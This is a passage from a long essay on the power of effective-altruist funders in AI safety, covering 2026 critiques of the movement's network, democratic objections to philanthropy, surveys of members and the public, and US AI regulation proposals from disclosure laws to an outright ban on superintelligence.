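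Since then the Forum has let its users vote on how to divide a small donation fund, which resembles the first stage of her plan, but no large funder has put its main decisions to a vote. Coefficient and SFF publish most of their grants, with some gaps and delays. Some grantees now have several funders. The research group FAR.AI, for example, lists Coefficient, SFF and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But most of those funders are still close to the field, so having several of them doesn't meet her demand that organisations persuade outsiders.

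EA's defenders were therefore right when they repeated to AFP in November 2026 that it has no leader, but this reply is incomplete. Although nobody can give orders to the whole movement, a funder with half the money can still influence which projects exist. Unlike Gosplan, which had a chairman people could blame, EA often has nobody who was formally responsible for preventing a problem, and MacAskill saw this as another disadvantage.

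### The network investigations of 2026

During the government campaign of September 2026, several writers on the right claimed to have found a hidden organisation behind the warnings about AI. They started with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and posted a warning that drew more than 170 million views. DataRepublican, a conservative blogger who tracks nonprofits' finances, said that others had traced the funding behind the calls for a slowdown and kept finding effective altruists, and then announced a map of the whole EA network.

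In the essay introducing the map, the blogger argues about motives as well as money. The blogger claims that effective altruists multiply the chance of each outcome by its value. In this view, they think extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, so they will accept coercion, one-sided pauses and perhaps a world government to prevent it. The blogger then cites Hayek against anyone who claims they can calculate the future.

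In 2025 about half of effective altruists' money went to global health. If they reasoned the way the blogger describes, almost all of it would have gone to preventing extinction. Some longtermists do make arguments like this, and the Hayekian objection to their numbers deserves an answer. But the grant records show that the movement as a whole doesn't follow the argument to its conclusion, so the argument is a poor guide to what any particular member would do.

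The Stanford Review names more people and gives more evidence. It traces links between effective altruism and two groups: the two nonprofits that helped organise the July open letter on pacing AI, and the researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Page Hedley, a leader of one of the nonprofits, opened an EA Forum account in 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy. For others, the evidence includes where they studied, whom they married and, in one case, whom they used to date.

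Several of the funding links are real. Manifund reports that Coefficient is giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, one of the two groups that investigated the attack. The Review could also have cited Moskovitz's $29 million for SFF, which supports Encode AI, the other nonprofit behind the letter.

Other links are weaker. The Review states that Tallinn founded and currently leads both SFF and the Future of Life Institute, another of Encode's supporters. He is SFF's original and largest donor, but a separate company runs SFF's grant process, and that company has its own chief executive and a board of two other people. He was one of five founders of the Future of Life Institute. Another founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, became its president and public face, and its largest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

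The Review also notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after the fund had collapsed, so the gift isn't evidence about him. The Review describes Jason Crawford, who founded another leader's former employer, as an effective altruist. Crawford is known for promoting progress studies, a movement that wants faster technological growth. In 2021 he asked effective altruists on the EA Forum why the two movements disagreed, but critics can also post there, so using the forum doesn't make him an effective altruist.

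The Review's best evidence is the timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post appeared. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet within 15 minutes three accounts had shared the post, including those of Encode's general counsel and a well-known AI forecaster. Coxon had obviously arranged the interview beforehand, and some of the others probably knew what was coming. People who resign in protest often prepare their publicity like this. The timing is evidence of a plan to promote one resignation, but not evidence that two members of Congress, 1,300 employees and the heads of rival companies were part of it.

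### What a funding link can prove

Sharing a funder is weaker evidence that two organisations work together when the field has few funders. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 70% of AI safety organisations receive money from Coefficient. Two organisations picked at random would both be grantees 49% of the time, even if their staff had never spoken. An investigator who checks AI safety groups for Coefficient's money will therefore keep finding it. That confirms that funding is concentrated, but gives little reason to think that any two grantees are working together.

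A grant also does not show whether the recipient shared the funder's views before receiving it. A funder may pay people to change their minds or choose people who already agree with it. Either practice can narrow a field over time, because people with other views find it harder to get funding.

A funder's critics can also be its grantees. Vox accepted Bankman-Fried's money and published Cremer's attack on the movement he had financed two months after his exchange collapsed. Cremer listed Vox's Future Perfect section among the outlets through which EA donors spread their ideas. A map of the network would link Bankman-Fried to Vox, but the link would not show what Vox published.

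Evidence that one organisation created another is more persuasive. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, reported earlier in 2026 that staff at the Center for AI Safety had founded Humans First, a group that appealed to conservatives. The Center is a nonprofit that has received more than $12 million from Coefficient. In August a student protest campaign called Irreplaceable began hiring organisers. Protos found that one of the campaign's strategists also worked for the Center, and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said the campaign started there. The campaign's website lists no donors.

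If these reports are right, one organisation helped to start campaigns aimed at both the right and the left. People who join what looks like a spontaneous movement have reason to want to know who started it and who is paying. Wanting support from both sides is not improper, and companies that oppose AI rules also pay for campaigns. Meeting Cremer's demand that institutions publish their funders would have answered the complaint.

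The treatment of grantees who dissent could be evidence that funders control opinion. Another effective altruist told Cremer that after criticising the system, they had been labelled a troublemaker who should not get funding. Cremer didn't name the person, so outsiders can't check the story. In a case that is on the record, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth in October 2026 because of public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The company that runs SFF's grant process also says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

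A donor may have good reasons not to fund threats or abuse, and Wentworth can still look for money elsewhere. But under a rule against inflaming debate, the funder decides what counts as inflammatory, and a researcher who depends on SFF might avoid saying things the rule was never meant to cover. This matters more when few other funders would consider the application, as is still the case in AI safety.

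## Elite membership, democratic consent and what surveys show

Having more funders would give AI safety researchers more places to apply without giving the public a say in the grants. Some critics think the public's lack of a say is the main fault in effective altruism. They believe a privileged few have no right to settle matters that belong to a whole public, and they would object even if every grant did as much good as its funder hoped. Evidence that bednets save lives therefore can't answer their objection by itself.

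### Whether donors should rank one another's causes

An early version of this criticism came from two people who worked on rating charities. Ken Berger ran Charity Navigator, a site that rates American charities, and Robert Penna advised it. In *The Elitist Philanthropy of So-Called Effective Altruism*, Berger and Penna (2013) accused effective altruists of "charitable imperialism". They wanted donors to look for the best charity within a cause but objected to ranking the causes themselves. Peter Singer had said in a talk that it was clearly better to cure 2,000 people of blindness in developing countries than to provide a guide dog for one blind American. Berger and Penna thought each donor should make that choice.

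They also predicted that effective altruism would centralise giving, with experts deciding where the money goes, because few donors could make such comparisons themselves. This has partly come true within the movement, since Coefficient and GiveWell guide most of the money, but not in charity as a whole. Experts can still dominate a small field within it. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), Alice Crary describes ratings groups guided by EA as "king-makers" among animal charities, because they raise up the organisations they consider effective and partly defund many others.

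William MacAskill answered Berger and Penna in *What Charity Navigator Gets Wrong About Effective Altruism*. He imagined a fire in which a passer-by can save either a family of five or a painting worth $20,000. Nobody would accept a passion for the arts as a reason to save the painting, he argued, so it is no better a reason to give $20,000 to a gallery when the money could save several lives. Penna had argued that freedom of conscience protects a donor's choice of cause. MacAskill replied that this makes sense for choices that affect nobody else, such as whom to sleep with, but that a donation helps some people and leaves others to die.

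This is a good answer to the claim that nobody may compare causes, but it also helps the democratic critics. If a gift affects other people enough that strangers may criticise it, those people can reasonably ask for a say in it. MacAskill compared effective altruists to triage nurses, who treat heart attacks before coughs, but a nurse works under rules that a hospital or health service has to defend in public.

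### Lechterman's argument from power

The political philosopher Theodore Lechterman has made the democratic objection in most detail. *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (Lechterman 2020) starts from the premise that people stay poor mainly because they lack decent and stable institutions, such as courts, tax systems and public health services. On this view, malaria is partly a failure of government, and a charity that hands out nets treats a symptom. Paraguay eliminated malaria, and the World Health Organization credited the government's policies.

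Lechterman then argues that aid can weaken the institutions needed to solve the underlying problem. If foreigners supply free bednets, citizens have less reason to press their government for them, and charities may hire skilled staff away from public agencies. He complains that GiveWell knew of this danger in 2016 but wrote that it had "little sense" of how much it mattered for its top bednet charity. He thinks cash transfers carry a similar risk, because they relieve pressure on a government to set up its own assistance.

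The rest of Lechterman's case does not depend on nets having side effects. He borrows a definition of freedom from republican political philosophers, who hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will, even if they never do. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Donors decide what a village gets and for how long, and they can withdraw it if they feel unappreciated or if a new study favours another charity. He concludes that donors dominate the villagers, however kindly they behave.

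He also argues from equality that wealth is no reason to give someone more influence over how a community develops, so donors who fund only what fits their own beliefs about value treat the residents' judgement as inferior. He thinks even a cash programme does this if foreigners start it without going through the local democratic process. To show that poor people care about such treatment, he cites interviews with 60,000 people in 50 countries, in which those in severe poverty tended to complain more of powerlessness, shame and humiliation than of pain or discomfort.

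Lechterman also questions whether the money belongs to the donors. If rich countries gained part of their wealth through colonialism and unfair trade rules, that part is a debt, and a debtor has no right to attach conditions or to look for the most cost-effective creditor. He admits that nobody knows how much of their wealth came this way. The argument is weaker against a particular donor than against rich countries in general, because an individual may struggle to work out what she owes and to whom.

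Critics who argue this way usually tell donors to campaign for political reform instead. Lechterman warns that this could recreate the same problems. Oxfam persuaded Ghana's government to spend more oil money on small farmers, and Singer estimated that the campaign had a one-year return of 580% on its cost. Lechterman replies that the campaign relied on expertise and local partnerships Oxfam had spent decades building, and that donors could not have justified that work by measuring each campaign. Lechterman adds that the next budget might reverse the gain.

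Lechterman also argues that rich campaigners may drown out everyone else. His example is a group of American foundations, including the Gates Foundation, that spent nearly two decades promoting competition and performance targets in public schools. Surveys showed that ordinary Americans were much less keen on market-oriented reforms than the wealthy were. He compares using greater wealth in a political argument to shouting down opponents at a town meeting, since neither money nor a loud voice makes an opinion more credible.

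His essay is about poverty, but this part applies even better to AI safety, because an AI law would bind people who couldn't afford to argue against it.

Lechterman suggests three ways to reduce the problem. Donors can run aid programmes as trials and hand them over to local authorities if residents approve. They can pay for poor people to organise and speak for themselves, although foreign money may discredit such groups or end up with local elites. Or they can campaign only to counteract other powerful interests, such as tobacco companies that advertise in developing countries.

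AI safety donors could claim that they are offsetting the AI industry's influence. According to Transformer's April 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives has reported raising more than $75 million to promote the industry's views. But this would justify only matching the industry's influence, not outspending nurses or small businesses that want fewer rules.

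### Rubenstein on the people effective altruists help

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein concedes more to the movement. In *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, her 2016 review of books by Singer and MacAskill, she accepts that some charities do vastly more good than others and that even rough estimates can show it. In MacAskill's version of the guide dog example, the money for one dog could instead prevent blindness in 500 people with trachoma, an eye infection. Rubenstein imagines one of them asking a donor why he is paying for one five-hundredth of a dog. She thinks donors should have to face this question, though she doesn't consider it unanswerable.

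She worries most about what she calls the movement's "hidden curriculum", the lessons members pick up without anyone stating them. They learn to see themselves as heroic rescuers and to treat doing good as a largely individual project. They also learn that they needn't listen to the people they want to help, and that anger is out of place.

Poor people rarely have the time or money to become effective altruists. Activists in poor countries are usually already committed to a local problem, so a debate about which cause matters most is of little use to them. Effective altruists therefore discuss poverty mainly with one another. Rubenstein reports that an organiser at an effective altruism (EA) conference said EA "could be the last social movement we ever need", and she wonders whether he would have thought so if he had spent more time listening to people who face injustice.

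She makes a related point about anger. If corrupt officials have drained the health budget, a child's malaria is an injustice as well as bad luck. Someone who thinks only about welfare sees it as bad luck, and a donor who feels no anger may not ask who took the money.

Rubenstein admits she can't show how far members have absorbed these lessons. GiveWell's later survey of Kenyan and Ghanaian families addresses part of her complaint, but answering a questionnaire gives people less influence than helping to choose the questions. She doesn't assume that political campaigners listen any better. After Congress required American companies to report on minerals from conflict zones in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Congolese and American activists argued that the law had made miners' lives much worse.

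### Replies to the democratic objection

Every donor makes choices for other people. Rubenstein's review begins with Carol Sue Snowden, a librarian in Ohio who left more than $1 million to the Columbus library and seven schools. The pupils didn't vote on the gift, but most people would admire her for it. If it is wrong in itself for a private person to choose whom to help, Snowden did wrong too. Lechterman accepts that his worries apply to philanthropy in general. The reply therefore shows that effective altruists aren't unusual in making such choices, but it doesn't show that the choices are acceptable. Effective altruists also differ from Snowden in scale, since they have advised 150,000 other donors.

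Another reply is that democracy often excludes the people with most to gain. Kenyan mothers can't vote for the government that sets the American aid budget, and future generations and farm animals can't vote anywhere. Handing a foundation's money to Congress would give Americans more say over it without giving Kenyan families any. Lechterman could answer that Kenyan mothers can vote in Kenya, so a charity should seek approval there. A charity that works through Kenya's health ministry partly does so, although a minister has little reason to turn down free bed nets.

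Defenders can point out that elites steer public money too. Rwandan villagers didn't vote for the American nutrition programme that economists later compared with cash, and few American voters have probably heard of it. Moving a decision from a foundation to a government agency may only put different experts in charge. But voters can remove a government and legislators can demand its records, while voters can't remove Dustin Moskovitz from control of his fortune. This accountability matters more than whether the public makes each decision itself, which it rarely does.

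Lechterman notes that some republican philosophers think competition among benefactors can reduce domination, because people who can turn to another benefactor depend less on any one of them. On this view, the concentration of AI safety funding matters morally, apart from its effect on research. A village that could choose among several charities would also be freer than one that had to rely on a single charity, even if both received the same bed nets.

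Someone might still say that equal status is worth little to a child dying of malaria. Lechterman allows exceptions for dire emergencies, but he also claims that many people would accept a shorter and less comfortable life to escape some kinds of domination. His evidence doesn't quite show this, because people who complain more of humiliation than of discomfort haven't said they would risk a child's life to avoid it. The families in GiveWell's survey weighed children's lives against money, not against power over how the money was spent. Researchers could ask about that choice too, which would help show how much weight the objection deserves.

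### Who belongs to effective altruism

The research group Rethink Priorities runs a regular survey of the movement. In 2024, 2,078 people took part.

| Characteristic | Respondents in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Age | median 31, up from 25 in 2014 |
| Gender | 69% men, 26% women, 5% other |
| Ethnicity | 75% white, 10% Asian, 5% more than one |
| University, among those who named one | almost 80% attended one ranked in the world's top 200, almost 30% one in the top 25 |
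| Country of residence | US 34%, UK 14%, rest of Europe 32%, elsewhere 20% |
| Politics | 70% left or centre-left, 12% centre, 7% libertarian, 4.5% right or centre-right |

Respondents chose to take part, and nobody knows the movement's actual make-up, so the researchers can't say how representative the sample is. They suspect that less involved members are less likely to answer. The number of respondents has fallen by around 40% since the 2022 survey.

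Lechterman described effective altruists as largely white, male, Anglo-American millennials. Most respondents are indeed white, most are men and many are around 30, but slightly over half live outside the United States and Britain. If gender, ethnicity and country were unrelated, only about a quarter would be white men living in either country. The survey results better fit Rubenstein's description of a movement without the people it tries to help. About 7% of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, and half of those were in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. Very few can have come from the African districts where bednet charities do much of their work.

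The respondents are more elite in education than in income. One of the researchers has remarked that members tend to come from strikingly well-off backgrounds, but that earlier surveys found surprisingly low incomes, probably because many respondents were students or had just started work. The respondents are also ordinary members, most of whom have no control over large grants.

The researchers asked respondents to place themselves on a scale from left to right, with separate options for libertarians and others. They didn't ask about socialism, and many people on the left support markets. Changes over time suggest that respondents were not moving towards communism. Of 228 people who placed themselves on the left in 2022 and could be traced in 2024, 61 had moved to the centre-left. Of 292 people on the centre-left, 32 had moved to the centre and only seven to the left. However, the researchers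 could trace only about a quarter of the original respondents.

### People who work on AI safety

Surveys of AI safety workers are smaller. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) drew on about 125 alignment researchers, out of a few thousand in the field, and covered their demographics, personalities and views. A volunteer sample of that size can show which opinions exist in the field but is a weak guide to its exact make-up.

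In February 2026, 59 people in the community concerned with existential risk, meaning threats such as human extinction, allowed researchers to publish their forecasts. Their median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would die out or permanently lose power before 2100. AI researchers in general seem to have different priorities. When a survey asked them what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% gave answers about existential risk. The questions were different, and someone can take extinction seriously while worrying more about a likelier harm. Still, a citizen who wanted to leave AI policy to experts would have to decide which experts to trust.

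Insiders have criticised the field's isolation too. Transformer cites a survey from two years earlier in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named the community's big mistakes, mainly overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust people's stated motives when the results are the same as those of deliberately seeking power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, thought people would suspect something had gone wrong if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change.

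### What the public wants from AI policy

American polls suggest that the public wants what AI safety advocates are asking for, though critics who describe them as a vanguard tend to assume it doesn't. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. About 58% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

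In spring 2025 Gallup asked around 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those asked, 80% preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed. In the March 2026 Ipsos poll that Singer cites, 66% agreed that AI development should slow down. Agreement with a single statement is weaker evidence than a choice between two, because some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, but the three results point the same way.

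These majorities weaken the claim that an elite is imposing caution on an unwilling country, but they don't amount to consent to any particular scheme. Suppose the 66% who want AI to slow down were evenly split between licences for the most powerful models, fewer data centres and protection for jobs. Only 22% of the public would support each plan, and most people might oppose whichever one Congress passed. Legislators also can't learn from a poll how much people would give up for a slower pace, or whether they would accept inspections of private computers.

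The public's reasons may also differ from the movement's. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll by the group Seismic found that existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance ranked much higher. The poll also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. People often support the same law for different reasons, but a law written to prevent extinction might do nothing for people who supported it because they feared losing their jobs.

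### The case for a broader movement

Transformer argues that AI safety needs ordinary people, partly because its old approach was deliberately secretive. Many early advocates avoided publicity because they feared that talk of superintelligence would start a race to build it, and they preferred to persuade researchers, executives and officials in private. In Transformer's account, this left the public debate to industry lobbyists and populist politicians. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

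Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First wants the movement to recruit people AI already affects, because he thinks they will fight hardest. They might include graduates who can't find work and women humiliated by faked sexual images. He thinks these harms and the danger of extinction both arise because a few investors and executives hold great power and answer to nobody.

The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He thinks AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. He adds that a coalition campaigning for everything from child safety to limits on data centres might win those laws and stop campaigning on extinction risk. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate anyway, and will listen to whichever groups take part.

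A larger movement would probably make AI safety more powerful, but it would answer the democratic objection only if new members could change its aims. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to spread the message in their own communities. The word "surrogates" suggests that someone else has already written the message. The Dossier reported that staff at an AI safety nonprofit founded McCoy's group, Humans First, which raises the same doubt about whether new members could change its aims.

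Lechterman's proposal to help people speak for themselves would require more of donors, who would have to keep funding a group of laid-off translators even after it decided that extinction was not its priority. Leicht regards that outcome as the danger of a popular movement, but a donor who ruled it out in advance would be paying people to support the donor's views instead of consulting them.

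## Whether AI safety proposals amount to planning an industry

Coefficient Giving can refuse to fund a research group, but it can't stop a company from training an AI model the way a law could. Most AI safety bills therefore involve compulsion, and whether they amount to planning depends on what they would let officials decide.

For two decades, American aviation had both an economic planner and a safety regulator. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airline could fly which route and what it could charge, and in forty years it never let a new company join the major carriers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and can ground them, but airlines choose where to fly and at what price. In 1978 Congress voted to end the board's control over fares and routes but kept the FAA. Most AI safety proposals resemble the FAA, though a few would also give officials enough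 discretion to plan the industry as the board did.

### Laws that require disclosure

The mildest laws leave safety decisions to the companies and make them publish what they decide. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Officials don't approve models, and a company could comply with the law even if outsiders thought its framework reckless.

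The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a weaker version, closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that these state measures and several foreign ones are converging on published safety frameworks. A Michigan bill would add yearly audits by outside firms.

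Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic supported all three state laws, defends this approach partly on Hayek's grounds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he accepts "the Hayekian point" that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the dangers of AI would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Disclosure would show legislators what was happening inside the companies before they wrote anything stricter, so on this view the state laws are partly a way to collect knowledge that officials admit they lack.

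The information that companies disclose under safety laws may be poor, however. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy SB 53 while relying on another in practice, and suspects that a determined company could game any risk report legislators might specify.

Congress has argued mostly about whether to replace the state laws. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing their contents into federal law, which would then preempt, or override, the state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported. Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called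 the bill a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies.

Preemption is awkward for opponents of planning because a single light rule is easier for companies to comply with than fifty different ones, but it also stops states such as California and Michigan from experimenting with different laws. As of December 2026, Congress had passed neither version. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

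### SB 1047 and the duty to take care

California came close to a stricter law before it settled on disclosure. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. In its final form, it would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and passed the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. They would also have had to keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

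*The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, attacked an earlier draft that would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government. The writer claimed that developers would have to prove beforehand that a model could never cause critical damage, and that the division, probably full of "E.A.-influenced AI doomers", could block any research proposal it disliked.

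This was an exaggeration. By the same article's count, the bill contains more than 30 variations of the word "reasonable", and a duty to be reasonable is much weaker than a duty to prove that harm is impossible. Developers would have certified their own compliance, so the division would not have approved projects one by one. But the writer was right that vague words give power to whoever interprets them. Legislators removed the division from the bill that August.

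OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by use, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Wiener returned with a disclosure bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Sankar's comparison suggests the sponsors were a vanguard, but a vanguard would not usually accept a veto as they did.

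### Permits and emergency powers

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wanted the federal government to license advanced AI. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) is a model bill for members of Congress to adopt or borrow from. In the *Release* announcing the bill, the center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, said he envisioned AI "safe enough that we can enjoy its benefits without undermining humanity's future".

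The draft would have created a new agency run by a single administrator appointed by the president. According to Reason, companies would have needed a permit before developing covered systems, and the agency could have attached conditions or halted a project if its model proved too capable. Open-source projects would have had to check that each user had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Anyone who bought, sold or gave away even one high-performance AI chip without the right form would have committed a crime. The draft offered a quick exemption for narrower products such as fraud detection.

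The emergency powers went further and would have let the administrator shut down the frontier AI industry for six months without anyone else's approval. If the president declared an AI emergency, the administrator could also have seized and destroyed hardware and sent guards to remove people from buildings. Reason also objects to provisions that would have made the agency hard to correct. The agency could have tightened rules more easily than loosened them, its budget would have come from its own fees and fines, and the draft exempted it from the law that lets Congress quickly cancel new regulations.

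This draft comes closer to central planning than the other American drafts, though it still falls some way short. The administrator would not have told companies what to build or allocated chips the way Gosplan allocated steel. But an official who can put any condition on a permit may in practice choose which companies survive, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. Deciding whose interest in a program is "pro-social" also comes close to imposing one scale of value. Most important, the draft weakened the usual ways voters and legislators correct an agency.

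No member of Congress had sponsored the draft when Reason attacked it. The Center for AI Policy's next version, *Model Legislation* (2025), which also did not become law, based permits on independent private audits but kept the hardware monitoring and emergency powers.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The AI company employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for much less than a permit system. Its signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They also wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). As thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter does not specify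 who would operate these mechanisms, which a critic of planning most needs to know.

The signatories turned to government because no company wants to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains this with a standard example from game theory. Suppose two companies would both prefer a careful race to a reckless one. Each still does better by speeding up, whether or not its rival slows down, so both end up in the reckless race. An enforceable rule could give them the careful race they both prefer.

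In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law forbids such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting technical progress.

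The middle step resembles a cartel. Rivals who agree to limit how fast they improve their products are usually breaking competition law, which is why Amodei wants government support. Hayek placed this kind of arrangement halfway between competition and central planning. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told the companies to police themselves without a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, also disliked the plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of seeking technological barriers and regulatory monopolies.

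At the end of November, Amodei (2026) put more weight on law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining five principles for a federal bill. Frontier companies would assess the risks of each new model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed private auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators. He still thought a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

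His fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, with exceptions for safety work. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

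An example shows why the comparison is apt. If a company finishes a better model every 120 days and must wait 90 days before using it for research, it can use its newest model for 30 days before the next one arrives. If AI speeds up the work so that a new model arrives every 60 days, the best model the company may use for research will be one or two generations behind its newest. The same rule therefore slows development more as development speeds up, and no official has to decide how many models the company should produce.

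The fifth principle gives officials more to decide. An agency would set capability thresholds and block companies from training or deploying models above them without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei proposes no specific thresholds and prefers this method to caps on computing power. A cap would be simpler to check, but if officials divided a fixed amount of computing among companies, they would be rationing an input much as Soviet planners did. Capability thresholds avoid this rationing, but they require someone to make the harder judgement of how capable a model can be before it needs further safety improvements.

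### Bans and an international halt

Some campaigners want to stop the most advanced work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety wrote about it.

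In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned a similar demand into a bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

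After the pause, companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. The department could order that systems it thought dangerous be taken offline, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the bill was still in committee in late 2026 and that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. Regulators would have to decide when a system was good enough at enough tasks to count as superintelligent, and they might have to do so quite early because the definition includes systems that only match people.

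The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, wants governments to go beyond national law. Its stated objective, which Reason quotes, is to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". In 2025 its researchers drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, forbid some research and track advanced chips to detect violations. People could keep using existing AI systems. Reason adds that Yudkowsky called for bombing rogue data centres and threatening nuclear war. He did write in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but the claim about nuclear war overstates his position, which was that countries should accept some risk of it to stop dangerous training.

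| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could decide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Companies, with state officials checking | Which safety practices to adopt and publish | SB 53 in force; RAISE starts in January |
| SB 1047 | Developers and auditors, then courts | Whether precautions were reasonable | Dead since Newsom's 2024 veto |
| Center for AI Policy's model bill | One federal administrator | Who may develop advanced AI, and on what terms | Never law |
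| Amodei's five principles | A federal agency and licensed auditors | Whether a company may train, use or release a model | An outline, with no bill |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A new federal department | Which advanced systems may proceed below a permanent ban | In committee |
| MIRI's halt | Governments, by treaty | Where to set the limit on AI training | A draft that no government has adopted |

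None of these proposals would set the price of an AI product, tell investors where to put their money or order a company to make anything. In the cotton mill example, the planners decided how much a sheet and a towel were worth. A safety rule is more like a ban on a flammable dye, which restricts the mill but leaves its owners to choose what to weave. The bills by Sanders and Casar and by the Center for AI Policy involve a single authority and compulsion, but they don't plan what the industry should produce.

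A restriction can still determine output if it is tight enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. It had no target for the number of reactors, but its strict licensing arguably helped keep the number of new ones near zero, along with cost overruns and weak demand for electricity. A ban on superintelligence would aim to keep output of one product at zero. Its effect on the rest of the industry would depend on how officials defined what was banned.

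### Whether anyone knows enough to give permission

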